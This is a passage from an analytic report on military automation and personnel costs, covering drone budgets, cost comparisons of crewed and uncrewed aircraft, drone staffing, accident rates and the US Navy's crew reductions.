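| United States, 2027 request | All "drone dominance" money and other autonomous or remotely operated systems | 4.9% |
| United States, 2027 request | The same, but only the purchases within drone dominance | 2.5% |
| Japan, 2026 | Contracts for uncrewed systems | 3.1% |
| Japan, 2025 | Contracts for uncrewed systems | 1.3% |
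| South Korea, 2027 | AI and combined crewed and uncrewed units | 1.0% |
| South Korea, 2027 | The same, plus drones and defences against them | Up to 2.1% |

On the narrower American measure, Japan spends a larger share than the United States. Japan's share was less than half as large a year earlier, although its soldiers cost almost the same then. The Japanese figures also cover contracts that can take several years to pay off, and much of the American money depended on a bill that Congress might not pass.

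Even with better data, there would be too few countries to separate the possible explanations. South Korea has a falling birth rate, a hostile neighbour and rapidly rising conscript pay. Japan also has a falling birth rate and a hostile neighbour, and it has to compete for volunteers. In Ukraine, the war causes both the shortage of infantry and the danger to them. All three governments have also watched drones become cheaper and more effective during that war.

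These cases can rule out the strong claim that an army automates only once its soldiers become expensive, because South Korea is planning to remove nearly three-quarters of its border guards while many of them still earn less than the minimum wage. Cost may still play a smaller role, since higher pay might have made the same plans larger or faster.

Changes within one country would be a better test. In South Korea, pay for the highest conscript rank more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, after Yoon Suk Yeol promised large rises in his presidential campaign. The number of men reaching military age in those years depended on births about two decades earlier. If cost mattered, the Army should have begun automating more jobs soon after the pay rises, including jobs it could still fill. If scarcity mattered more, it should have started with jobs that were already vacant.

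## Cost studies of crewed and uncrewed aircraft

Aircraft provide some of the best evidence on whether uncrewed machines save money, because the US armed forces have flown crewed and uncrewed aircraft on similar missions for decades. Drones can cost less, but each still needs dozens of people on the ground, and much of the saving comes from how often the services fly each aircraft.

### The RQ-4 and the P-8

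The Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) covers three uncrewed and six crewed aircraft that gather intelligence. The uncrewed aircraft flew about twice as many hours a year as the crewed ones, and the services lost them at a considerably higher rate. CBO compared the whole-life costs of the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large Air Force drone that flies at high altitude, and the P-8 Poseidon, the Navy's crewed patrol aircraft.

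An RQ-4 costs 38 per cent less per flight hour than a P-8 when CBO counts only recurring costs such as crews, fuel and maintenance, and 17 per cent less when it adds the cost of acquiring the aircraft. The detailed figures appear in Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft*, a blog post that quotes the study at length. In the table, the acquisition cost per hour is the total cost per hour minus the recurring cost per hour, and each aircraft's lifetime hours are its price divided by its acquisition cost per hour.

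| | RQ-4 (uncrewed) | P-8 (crewed) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring cost per flying hour | $18,700 | $29,900 |
| Acquisition cost per flying hour | $16,500 | $12,400 |
| Life-cycle cost per flying hour | $35,200 | $42,300 |
| Acquisition cost per aircraft | $239 million | $307 million |
| Lifetime flying hours | about 14,500 | about 24,800 |

The RQ-4 is cheaper than the P-8 both to buy and to run, but its advantage per flying hour shrinks when the two costs are combined. The average RQ-4 flies far fewer hours in its life, so each hour accounts for a larger share of the purchase price. If the RQ-4 flew as many hours in its life as the P-8, its life-cycle cost would be about $28,400 an hour, or 33 per cent less than the P-8's. Its shorter life therefore removes about half of the possible saving.

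Crashes explain part of that shorter life. Between 1994 and 2019 the Air Force lost RQ-4s at a rate of 23 per million flying hours, while the Navy had lost no P-8s. Replacing 23 aircraft at $239 million each would cost $5.5 billion, or $5,500 for every hour flown. That overstates the cost of crashes, because an aircraft has usually used some of its service life before it crashes.

A better estimate needs a simple formula. Let T be the hours an aircraft would last without a crash and λ the chance of losing it in any one hour. The average aircraft then flies

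(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ hours

If CBO's figures already allow for losses at the past rate, an RQ-4 flies 14,500 hours on average, and one that never crashed would fly about 17,600. Crashes then add about $2,900 to the acquisition cost of each flying hour. Without them, the RQ-4 would be 24 per cent cheaper than the P-8 instead of 17 per cent. The saving would disappear only if the loss rate tripled, to about 70 per million hours. A buyer who looked only at these costs would therefore accept a drone that crashed much more often than the RQ-4.

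CBO's cost comparison of the P-8 and the RQ-4 has several weaknesses. The P-8 hunts submarines and can carry much more equipment than the RQ-4, so a flying hour of one is not a substitute for a flying hour of the other. CBO used the Navy's projections for the P-8, which assume 589 flying hours a year, although the fleet had recently flown more. More flying would lower the P-8's cost per hour, but its upkeep may become more expensive as it ages. CBO did not put a dollar value on having people aboard, which it thought could make some missions more valuable and more likely to succeed, or on having nobody aboard to be killed or captured.

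Acquisition Talk suggests that a fairer test would compare the crewed E-11A with the EQ-4B, a version of the Global Hawk, because both carried the same communications relay. The post also puts the recurring costs of the crewed RC-26, a small propeller aircraft, and the MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper drones at roughly $5,000 an hour or less. The crewed E-8, a converted airliner full of radar equipment, cost about $100,000 an hour. An aircraft's size and payload can evidently affect its running costs far more than whether anyone is aboard.

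### The people behind one drone

The Air Force keeps an MQ-1 or MQ-9 over a target day and night by rotating four aircraft. In 2021 CSIS put the staff for one such patrol at 108, with 49 at a control centre, usually in the United States, and 59 at a base near the operation.

| Role | People for one continuous patrol |
|---|---|
| Pilots | 13 |
| Sensor operators, who control the cameras | 13 |
| Maintainers | More than 54 |
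| Mission coordinators and others | Fewer than 28 |

Ten of the pilots and ten of the sensor operators fly the mission from the control centre. The other three pilots and three sensor operators handle take-off and landing at the forward base, because signals to and from a high-orbit satellite take about half a second, which is too long for a pilot in the United States to land the aircraft by hand. At least two pilots and two sensor operators are on duty at any moment for a single aircraft over the target, so taking the pilot out of the cockpit has not reduced the number of pilots at work.

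In *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Norton (2016) explains that one seat needs ten people because it must be staffed every hour of the year and crews also need days off, leave, and time for training and paperwork. The RQ-4 needs 15 people for each seat.

Neither count includes the intelligence analysts who study the video and intercepted signals. CSIS leaves them out, reasoning that a crewed aircraft collecting the same data would need as many. That is fair when the two aircraft fly the same number of hours, but drones fly much more, so buying them has increased the number of analysts the services need.

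At the average costs given earlier, 108 service members cost their service about $14.4 million a year and the whole government about $28.9 million.

These drones did not let the Air Force employ fewer people overall. Military spending on uncrewed aircraft rose from $284 million in 2000 to $3.3 billion in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems*. By 2017 the MQ-1 and MQ-9 were flying 385,000 hours a year, roughly six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed intelligence aircraft combined. Commanders had wanted far more surveillance than the crewed fleet could supply, and they used the new hours as soon as they became available. CSIS concludes that drone units added to personnel and costs instead of replacing crewed units. This finding deserves some extra weight because it is unfavorable to General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9 and helped pay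 for the study.

### Keeping crews and automating their work

The Air Force has struggled to find and keep drone crews. In 2015 it began offering experienced drone pilots $15,000 a year to stay, and later raised this to as much as $35,000. Still, a fifth of its drone pilot posts and 28 per cent of its sensor operator posts were empty in September 2019. Even if all 13 pilots on a patrol received $35,000, the bonuses would total $455,000 a year, only about 3 per cent of what the service spends on the patrol's 108 people.

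Drones' clearest saving in personnel costs has been in training. Norton puts the cost of basic training at about $70,000 for a drone pilot, $749,000 for a pilot of transport or refuelling aircraft and $1.46 million for a fighter pilot. Training 13 drone pilots instead of 13 transport pilots saves about $8.8 million. The Air Force did not get this saving at first, because it transferred experienced pilots from crewed aircraft. It created a separate career for drone pilots only in 2010, when it could no longer transfer pilots fast enough.

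Greater autonomy has reduced some crews. The Army's MQ-1C Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator, takes off and lands by itself, and its operators steer by pointing and clicking, so it needs fewer people for launch and recovery. A Gray Eagle company has 128 soldiers for 10 to 12 aircraft, while the Air Force uses 108 people for four. This comparison overstates the Army's advantage, because its companies don't have to keep a fixed number of aircraft in the air around the clock.

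The Air Force was slower to adopt automatic landing. Norton in 2016 and CSIS in 2021 both reported ten pilots and ten sensor operators per patrol at the control centre, so there is no sign that autonomy reduced those crews between the two reports. CSIS thought that automatic take-off and landing and remote taxiing could eliminate the launch and recovery crews, who make up 6 of the 108 people. Combining the jobs of pilot and sensor operator could remove another ten. Even an aircraft that needed no pilots or sensor operators would still need 82 people, about three-quarters of the present staff. Further reductions would have to come mainly from maintenance.

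The Air Force could also have saved money by filling some posts with sergeants or civilians. In Norton's figures, a captain costs about $57,000 a year more than a sergeant, so replacing 13 captains with sergeants would save roughly $740,000 a year on each patrol. Removing the six launch and recovery posts would save slightly more, about $800,000 at the average cost of a service member, but the change of rank needs no new technology. Norton also estimated that using civilians for launch, recovery and the flights to and from the target area would save the Air Force about $94 million over its five-year spending plan.

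The Army already had enlisted soldiers flying its drones, but the Air Force insisted on officers. In the defence law for fiscal 2017, Congress told the Air Force to use a significant number of enlisted operators. By 2021 it had let enlisted people fly the RQ-4 but had announced no plans to let them fly the MQ-9, where most of the vacancies were. If personnel costs had strongly influenced the Air Force's decisions about drones, it could easily have started by using enlisted operators instead of officers. Norton attributes part of the difference between the services to culture.

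### An estimate for carrier aircraft

The largest published saving comes from a different way of using drones. CNAS's *The $100 Billion Question* (2015) estimated that replacing the US Navy's F/A-18E/F carrier fighters with an uncrewed aircraft in the 2030s would save at least $30 billion over 30 years, and more likely over $100 billion.

Pilots must fly often to keep their skills, but software does not. CNAS calculated that a crewed fleet would need 463 aircraft: 240 in the carriers' air wings, 89 for training, 49 in maintenance depots and 85 to replace losses. Its most cautious case for an uncrewed fleet assumes only that the training squadron shrinks to 16 aircraft. Fewer aircraft then need depot maintenance, and fewer are lost because they fly less.

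Under the same rules, the smaller fleet would total about 364 aircraft. If each costs $130 million to buy and $29,000 an hour to fly, as CNAS expected for the F-35C fighter, the Navy saves about $13 billion on aircraft and $15 billion on flying. The combined saving of about $28 billion is close to the $30 billion minimum.

CNAS assumed that the drone would be at least as capable as a crewed fighter and would crash no more often. If it crashed twice as often, the saving in the cautious case would fall from about $28 billion to $18 billion, and it would take four times as many crashes to eliminate the saving. The Navy could therefore save money with a much less reliable aircraft, provided that it otherwise did its job and its crashes did no expensive damage to anything else.

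CNAS called its study a "think piece", and the reliability of its estimate depends on its assumptions about training. The drone's operators still need practice, and crewed aircraft may have to fly with the drone during exercises. CNAS kept some aircraft for joint training but left out what the Navy might save on schools and bases for new pilots.

### The NATO study

A NATO research group led by Britain, with Swedish and Estonian participation, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. Its full report is restricted, but Jaan Murumets, a member of the group, published a shortened version in Estonian, *Autonoomsete süsteemide kulumõjud* (2021).

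The group found that automation can save a lot of money in well-understood settings such as warehouses and ports, usually for less critical functions. It saw little reason to think that widespread use of autonomous systems would reduce the overall cost of defence, and called such savings a distant dream. A country's first autonomous system of a given type may cost more than continuing to use conventional equipment.

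Many of a new system's costs lie outside the machine itself, in instructors, mechanics, spare parts and perhaps new buildings. If an army moves its best mechanics to the new machines, less skilled people look after the older ones, which may then cost more to keep running. Machines that work faster can also use up spare parts and supplies sooner.

Partial replacement is especially expensive because an army that replaces half of its crewed vehicles has to support two kinds of equipment. Some costs of the old fleet, such as its training school, may hardly fall until the army retires its last crewed vehicle. Murumets also warns that a mixed force could perform worse than an improved conventional one, and that an army might be unable to put people back in those roles if the automated system stopped working.

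These are good reasons to doubt a simple price comparison, but they are not measurements, because the group developed a method for comparing systems and left each country to supply its own data. The group also assumed that an autonomous system joins an existing force whose headcount stays roughly the same. That may be realistic, given what happened with American drones, but it excludes most of the saving that advocates of automation hope for. The study therefore can't show what would happen if an army bought machines and cut posts.

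### Drones that fly beside fighters

The US Air Force is now buying collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), which could test some of these predictions. These jet-powered, partly autonomous drones will fly with crewed fighters. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) reports that officials expected each to cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. In March 2026 the official in charge said the price was below the target of $30 million, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026).

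The first production budget leaves some doubt about that figure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* describes the request, and Military Times reports that analysts expected it to buy roughly 30 aircraft. That gives a rough estimate of $33 million each, although the budget may cover more than the aircraft.

When the U.S. Air Force chose Beale Air Force Base in California as the preferred home for a CCA unit in May 2025, it said the drones would stay ready to fly but would fly very little, so the number of airmen supporting them would be "substantially lower than other weapons systems". It did not give a figure. The plan relies on the same reasoning as the CNAS estimate, that operators can train on simulators while the aircraft stay on the ground.

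It is too early to know whether this will work. The Air Force awarded the first production contracts for the drones in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). Four months later, Lieutenant General Linda Hurry, who runs the command responsible for maintaining Air Force equipment, said it was "just starting" to work out how to support them, which she described as an early start. But the service plans to have 500 by 2032 and had already begun buying them without a complete support plan.

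Her command is also already short of people. Harper (2026), in *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones*, reports about 8,200 vacant posts, including 2,600 at the centre that repairs aircraft, and a $14 billion shortfall in funding for spare parts. A drone that needs few mechanics would help. If it needs more than expected, the Air Force may have to take them from other aircraft, which is the kind of hidden cost that the NATO group described.

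The drones are unlikely to reduce total personnel soon, since the Air Force told Congress in 2025 that they would enhance crewed aircraft, not replace them. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, reports that the Air Force also wants another 500 drones to succeed the MQ-9. Some of those, however, could replace aircraft that now need 108 people for each patrol.

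When the Air Force has said it wants lower costs, it has mainly meant the cost of the aircraft. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* quotes the Air Force's aim for an earlier project, which was "to break the escalating cost trajectory of tactically relevant aircraft". A cheaper airframe would serve that aim even if the unit needed as many people as a fighter squadron.

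### How much of the saving comes from people

An RQ-4 flew an average of 945 hours a year between 2014 and 2018, so at $18,700 an hour it cost about $17.7 million a year to run. A P-8 flying the projected 589 hours a year at $29,900 an hour would cost about $17.6 million. By this rough estimate, the two aircraft cost about the same to run each year, and the RQ-4 is cheaper per hour because it flies about 60 per cent more hours.

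A P-8 that flew 945 hours would also cost less per hour, by an amount that depends on how much of its cost is fixed. If half of the $17.6 million were fixed, the cost would drop to about $24,300 an hour, and the RQ-4's advantage would shrink by half. The remaining advantage would come from people, fuel, maintenance and equipment together. If all $17.6 million were fixed, the RQ-4 would have no advantage. Personnel savings probably account for less than half of the difference in running costs, and possibly for none of it.

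Using personnel records, CSIS found that the personnel cost of each MQ-9 was similar to that of an F-22, one of the Air Force's most advanced crewed fighters. The MQ-9's cost per flying hour was much lower because it flew up to 1,500 hours a year. Most crewed intelligence aircraft flew between 400 and 800 hours, although the crewed MC-12 also passed 1,500 for a few years.

Including pensions and veterans' benefits would not change the cost comparison much. If a drone and a crewed aircraft need similar numbers of people, these benefits add about the same cost per aircraft. The drone would still spread that cost over more flying hours, so a service could do a fixed amount of flying with fewer aircraft and people, but the Air Force did much more flying instead.

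Nearly half of the cautious saving in the carrier estimate comes from buying fewer aircraft, and the rest comes from flying them less. Some of the money saved on flying would be mechanics' pay, but CNAS did not list that amount separately or assume that the Navy would need fewer operators. Collaborative combat aircraft may yet save more on personnel, but the only large reduction in their cost that has been quantified is their lower purchase price.

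## Accident records of military drones

In the early 2000s the US Air Force lost its Predator drones several times as often as its crewed aircraft, but kept sending them to war. From 2005 the Pentagon's published plans plotted drone accident rates beside those of the F-16 fighter and the U-2 spy plane. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) quotes the 2009 plan, which put the historical rate for drones at ten to a hundred times that of crewed military aircraft. The Air Force accepted a known, measured shortfall, but it is much less clear that it did so to save on personnel. Later drones had much lower accident rates.

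### How the Air Force counts accidents

The usual measure is the number of Class A mishaps, the most serious kind, per 100,000 flying hours:

rate = (Class A mishaps / hours flown) × 100,000

Under the Air Force's 2017 rules, a mishap was Class A if it killed or permanently and totally disabled someone, destroyed an aircraft, or cost at least $2 million. A type of aircraft with four such mishaps in 200,000 flight hours has a rate of 2 per 100,000 hours.

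The Class A category covers very different events. A fighter crash that kills the pilot counts the same as a drone crash in an empty desert. An engine fire that does $2 million of damage to a bomber also counts, even if the crew lands safely and the bomber flies again. Aircraft with expensive parts can therefore have many Class A mishaps without many crashes. Comparing Class A rates may make drones look closer to crewed aircraft than comparing destroyed aircraft would.

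Small drones are mostly missing from these figures. Under Pentagon rules, the loss of a drone weighing less than about 600 kg is not a Class A mishap unless the damage reaches the dollar threshold, and few drones of that size cost that much. The published record mainly covers three large aircraft: the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk.

The Air Force also leaves out losses to direct enemy action, which have recently far outnumbered accidents. By August 2026 the US military had lost at least 45 Reapers in the war with Iran, about a quarter of the fleet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). Two months earlier, The Washington Times (2026) cited a congressional count of 28. If Reapers still flew 292,000 hours a year, as the Air Force's did in fiscal 2017, those 45 losses would add about 15 per 100,000 flight hours to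 the yearly rate.

Some of the 45 may have been accidents. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that an unspecified number crashed after their communications links failed. A crash caused by broken equipment is an accident, but one caused by Iranian jamming is presumably a combat loss. Investigators may struggle to tell which happened when they can't reach the wreck.

### The Predator's early losses

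In the five years to fiscal 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 3.0 for the U-2 and 1.6 for the A-10, a crewed ground-attack aircraft (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008). Jaussi and Hoffmann report the flying hours, from which we can estimate how many aircraft of each type were lost.

| Aircraft | Hours flown in the five years | Losses per 100,000 hours | Implied number lost |
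|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 123,000 | 14.2 | 17 or 18 |
| U-2 | 65,000 | 3.0 | 2 |
| A-10 | 582,000 | 1.6 | 9 |

The U-2's rate is based on about two crashes, so one more would have raised it to 4.6. The Predator's rate was nearly nine times the A-10's, and that comparison is more reliable.

Jaussi and Hoffmann object that the comparison ignores the age of the designs. A new type of aircraft tends to crash more often, before engineers have found its faults and crews have learned to avoid trouble. The Predator had flown about 17,000 hours when the five years began, compared with 387,000 for the U-2 and nearly 3.8 million for the A-10.

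### From demonstration to war

The Predator was also less finished than most new aircraft. A service normally engineers an aircraft for production, tests it with ordinary crews, and prepares manuals and training before buying many. The Predator began in 1994 as an "advanced concept technology demonstration", a short project in which troops try out promising equipment before the Pentagon decides whether to buy it. Commanders sent it to watch Bosnia in 1995, while it was still a demonstration. It entered Air Force service in 1996 and was flying armed missions over Afghanistan by October 2001.

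Tvaryanas and Thompson found that this rapid start affected the design of the ground control station, the supply of technical manuals and the first training courses. Giese, Carr and Chahl (2013) similarly concluded that pressure to use the Predator in combat led the Air Force to order significant numbers of an early test version. Crews therefore fought from a control station that had not gone through the usual cycle of testing and redesign.

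A later crash shows how hard remote flying can be even with a more developed aircraft. In June 2016 a crew in Nevada took over a Reaper flying at 8,500 feet without noticing that its autopilot had a minimum altitude of 9,000 feet, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot thought something had gone wrong and used the "landing configuration" command, a quick way to take manual control that also turns off automatic stall protection. The pilot then went back to a checklist and missed the stall warnings, and the Reaper spiralled into the ground. A pilot on board might have felt the aircraft slowing.

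Air & Space Forces Magazine reported another case in which contract technicians set up the throttle in the control station incorrectly, and the pilot doing the preflight checks missed the mistake. During the mission, a different pilot moved the throttle to change altitude, and the engine went into reverse thrust.

Crew mistakes contributed to many early drone accidents. One study attributed two-thirds of the Predator's Class A mishaps between late 1999 and 2003 at least partly to human factors. Giese and colleagues found human error in 42 per cent of 52 Predator and Reaper mishaps between 2004 and 2012. The lower share is consistent with better training and controls, but the studies used different methods, and the share can fall simply because more engines fail. Pilots on board also make mistakes, and they accounted for 75 per cent of accidents in non-commercial general aviation in the United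 States in 2014.

The Predator had its worst years while experienced pilots from crewed aircraft were still flying it, so the use of cheaper pilots doesn't explain the early losses either. The experienced pilots were not well prepared for the Predator.

### The Reaper at equal flying hours

Jaussi and Hoffmann compared the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, with six crewed aircraft after each type had flown the same number of hours, to allow for the age of each design. They calculated each type's cumulative rate by dividing all its Class A mishaps up to that point by all its hours flown.

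| Total hours flown | MQ-9 | F-16 | F-15 | A-10 | U-2 | B-1 | F-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 225,000 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 506,250 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.3 | – |
| 1,139,063 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | – | – | – |

The Reaper's accident record is the best evidence that drones are not inherently much less safe than crewed aircraft. Its accident rate was initially higher than those of the F-22 and B-1, but lower than those of the F-16, A-10 and U-2. By 1.1 million flight hours, its rate was about half the F-16's. Jaussi and Hoffmann reported that only the difference from the F-16 was statistically significant.

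Their test of significance is unsound, however. They used the chi-square statistic, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all the points of comparison. That works for counts, because the random variation in a count depends on its size, but the size of a rate depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Comparing the Reaper with the F-15 in mishaps per 100,000 hours gives a statistic of 3.56, well below the cutoff of 12.59. Expressing the same crashes per million hours would give 35.6, well above it.

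The seven points are also not independent. The Reaper's first ten Class A mishaps all occurred within its first 52,000 hours and count toward its rate at every later point, so the points contain much less information than seven separate samples would. Jaussi and Hoffmann acknowledge that this is an unusual use of chi-square and say they meant it to describe the comparison, not to support statistical conclusions.

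Their appendix lists the yearly counts, which allow a simpler test. If one type has *a* mishaps and another has *b*, dividing and multiplying the observed ratio of their rates by e^(1.96√(1/a + 1/b)) gives the lower and upper ends of an approximate 95 per cent range for that ratio.

- By the end of fiscal 2016 the Reaper had 39 mishaps in 1.09 million hours. The F-16 had 73 in its first 1.02 million. The Reaper's rate was 0.50 times the F-16's, with a range of 0.34 to 0.74.
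- The F-15 had 45 mishaps in its first 1.16 million hours. The ratio is 0.92, with a range of 0.60 to 1.42.
- At about 195,000 hours the Reaper had 13 mishaps, and at about 192,000 the F-22 had 12. The ratio is 1.07, with a range of 0.49 to 2.34.

The Reaper's advantage over the F-16 early in its service therefore holds under a better test. The comparison with the F-22 includes too few mishaps to rule out that the Reaper was twice as accident-prone as the F-22, or half as accident-prone.

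The choice of comparison aircraft is a bigger problem than the statistics. The F-16, F-15 and A-10 reached a million hours in the mid-1980s, when flying in the Air Force was generally more dangerous. Fighter pilots also practise combat manoeuvres, while a Reaper spends most of its time circling. The Air Force had also flown Predators for a decade before the Reaper, so it already had experience with this kind of aircraft.

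Long flights also lower the Reaper's hourly mishap rate, because take-offs and landings are a small part of each mission. At 3.5 mishaps per 100,000 hours, a drone on 19-hour missions has one about every 1,500 flights. An F-16 with a rate of 6.8 on two-hour missions would have one about every 7,400 flights. The hourly rate is still a fair measure for an aircraft whose job is to keep watch.

Comparing different types in the same years removes the problem of old data. Adding up the yearly figures for fiscal 2010 to 2017 gives these rates:

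| Aircraft | Class A mishaps | Hours flown | Rate per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 | 9 | 219,000 | 4.1 |
| MQ-9 | 33 | 1,327,000 | 2.5 |
| B-1 | 3 | 168,000 | 1.8 |
| U-2 | 1 | 132,000 | 0.8 |

Of the crewed aircraft, the U-2 has the mission most similar to the Reaper's and by far the lowest mishap rate, but at the Reaper's rate it would have had only about three mishaps, so the difference could be due to chance. By this time the Reaper's mishap rate was within the range of the crewed aircraft compared with it.

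Comparing aircraft at equal flight hours shows whether drones mature as well as other aircraft, but not how much extra risk a buyer accepted. In 2005 the choice was between an immature drone and a mature spy plane, and the Predator's higher loss rate mattered to the buyer whatever had caused it. Jaussi and Hoffmann left out the MC-12, a small crewed surveillance aircraft, because it came from a civilian design that had flown for decades, but that experience would be a good reason for a buyer to choose it.

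### More recent accidents

By 2018 the accident rates of all three large drones had fallen sharply and levelled out, according to Air Force Times (2018). The Reaper had one bad year, fiscal 2015, when its Class A mishaps rose from four to ten and its yearly rate from 2.2 to 5.0. At least one of that year's crashes, in December 2014, followed the failure of a starter-generator, which starts the engine and then supplies electricity (*Failed Starter-Generator Caused Reaper Crash*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). By fiscal 2017 the yearly rate had fallen to 1.4.

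The Air Force's drones as a group still have more serious accidents per hour than its crewed aircraft. In fiscal 2021, the rates were 1.96 for drones and 0.94 for crewed aircraft (Air Force Times, 2022). In fiscal 2023, they were 2.91 and 1.18, and six Reapers were among the aircraft destroyed (Air Force Times, 2024). The drone rate was therefore between two and two and a half times the crewed rate in those years, though a few crashes can change a single year's rate a lot. The crewed average also covers many kinds of aircraft, including mature transports.

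When the Predator's accident rate was 6.6 per 100,000 hours, one Predator commander called it "unfair" to see the aircraft as accident-prone, because a small fleet was flying about ten times as many hours as a fighter wing. The heavy flying explains why people heard about so many crashes, but not the rate, which already accounts for hours flown. The trend better supported the commander's view, since the Predator's rate was falling faster than the F-16's had, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

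Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet* counts 12 Air Force Reapers lost in accidents between 2021 and April 2026, based on published investigations. The true number was higher, because the Air Force can take a year to publish an investigation. Defence Industry Europe, a trade publication, reports that accidents, weather and communications failures usually cause three or four losses a year.

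Some recent crashes had mechanical causes and others were the crew's fault. In December 2024, a crew ditched a Reaper in the Mediterranean after a catastrophic engine failure. Task & Purpose reports that investigators found no mistakes by the crew or the mechanics but had no wreckage to examine. In September 2023, an inexperienced pilot's errors, made worse by an overbearing supervisor, destroyed a $26.1 million Reaper, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*. In a crash in Africa, the pilot made an emergency radio call before dealing with a loss of thrust. Investigators found in a simulator that adjusting the throttle within 18 seconds would probably have saved the aircraft (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*).

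The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a crash on 31 August 2025 shows the precautions the Air Force takes with drones. A Reaper was returning from a 19-hour mission in the Middle East, its first flight with a newly installed engine. A chafed wire inside the fuel control unit probably sent a stray voltage to a valve, which closed and cut off the fuel. Two automatic and two manual attempts to restart the engine failed. The crew, flying it remotely from South Dakota, glided it to an isolated patch of desert, where its landing gear collapsed, and U.S. forces destroyed what was left. Nobody was hurt, and the loss was $23.6 million.

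Most types of Air Force aircraft must make a check flight after an engine change, but the Reaper doesn't have to. Nobody had told the crew that the engine was new. The board found no evidence that the maintenance work contributed to the crash, although it listed inadequate guidance among the relevant human factors. A short check flight probably would not have helped, because the engine ran normally for more than 18 hours before it failed.

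The rule still looks questionable on cost alone. At roughly $5,000 an hour, a two-hour check flight would cost about $10,000, so the flights would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss in every 2,360 engine changes. If the Air Force replaced each engine every 3,000 hours and flew as many hours as in fiscal 2017, it would make about 97 changes a year, and the flights would have to save one Reaper every 24 years to break even.

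### Why the Air Force accepted the losses

Having no one aboard made crashes easier to accept. On 29 March 2013 a Predator crew was due to leave an area of Afghanistan at 10:00 to avoid a storm. At 9:45 a base that expected an attack asked for support, and the crew and a weather technician agreed to stay up to half an hour longer. Lightning struck the ground within ten nautical miles at 9:56. The crew turned for home at 10:28, the aircraft flew into cloud, and at 10:39 the data link failed, probably because lightning had hit the Predator. Investigators blamed the lightning, not the crew. Lifetime personnel costs, such as pensions, played no part in the decision to stay. Risking a drone to protect the people at the base was reasonable, and the decision would have been much harder with a pilot in the cockpit.

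Drones can save money as well as lives because they have no crew to rescue. After Iran shot down an F-15E in April 2026, President Trump said the rescue had involved 68 fighters, 48 tankers, 13 rescue aircraft and four bombers. The United States lost two special operations aircraft in the rescue, each worth more than $100 million. Together they cost as much as at least seven Reapers at $30 million each. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who once oversaw drone pilots, told Task & Purpose that he would much rather have drones shot down than mount such rescues. This financial reason to take people out of aircraft does not depend on the cost of their pensions.

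The Predator's low price mattered too. If each one cost $5 million, 14.2 losses per 100,000 hours would cost $710 per flight hour. The U-2's 3.0 losses would cost the same if each aircraft were worth about $24 million, and a spy plane full of sensors was probably worth more. The Air Force could therefore lose Predators almost five times as often as U-2s and spend no more on replacements, even before counting the value of the pilots.

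Each continuous drone patrol took 108 people, which suggests that the Air Force did not accept these crashes to save on personnel. It got more surveillance in return.

Savings on people may have had more influence on later accidents. Basic training now costs much less for drone pilots than for transport pilots, but the $26.1 million Reaper lost in 2023 was worth as much as the savings from training 38 drone pilots. Contractors maintain some Reapers and handle some take-offs and landings, and contract technicians made the throttle mistake. Crews may also be overworked. The pilot and sensor operator in the August 2025 crash had each flown almost 60 times in 90 days. In *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, White (2026) says this is far more than most pilots of crewed aircraft fly. But none of this establishes that cheaper staffing causes more crashes. Investigators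 cleared the August 2025 crew, and a few cases can't show whether contractors make more mistakes than airmen.

The Air Force also worked to reduce its early loss rate. By fiscal 2011 the combined rate for its large drones had fallen to 3.8. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, an engineer at the service's safety centre credits design changes and re-engineering for the improvement. The Reaper came with more backup systems than the Predator, according to MilitarySpot, and recent investigations have valued lost Reapers at between $13 million and $26 million. A service has more reason to pay for backup systems when each crash costs that much.

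Military compensation rose quickly during the same decade, but the Air Force still spent money on making its drones safer. If higher personnel costs had made it more willing to tolerate unreliable drones, it should have become less interested in fixing them. Accident rates would probably have fallen somewhat even without the safety spending, as crews and engineers gained experience.

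## What happened when the US Navy cut its ships' crews

Between 2001 and 2009 the US Navy cut the enlisted crews of its cruisers and destroyers by about 16 per cent. In the same decade it began building the Littoral Combat Ship, a new class meant to sail with a core crew of only 40. The Navy said openly that it wanted to spend less on sailors, and it relied partly on technology to make up for the smaller crews. These decisions are the closest thing to a test of the claim that personnel costs lead armed forces to accept worse performance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then spent years examining the results.

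The Navy had a strong financial motive. In 2003 GAO described the crew as the largest single cost over a ship's life. The Navy took people off ships it already had, whereas the Air Force used its drones to do more flying.

### Optimal manning

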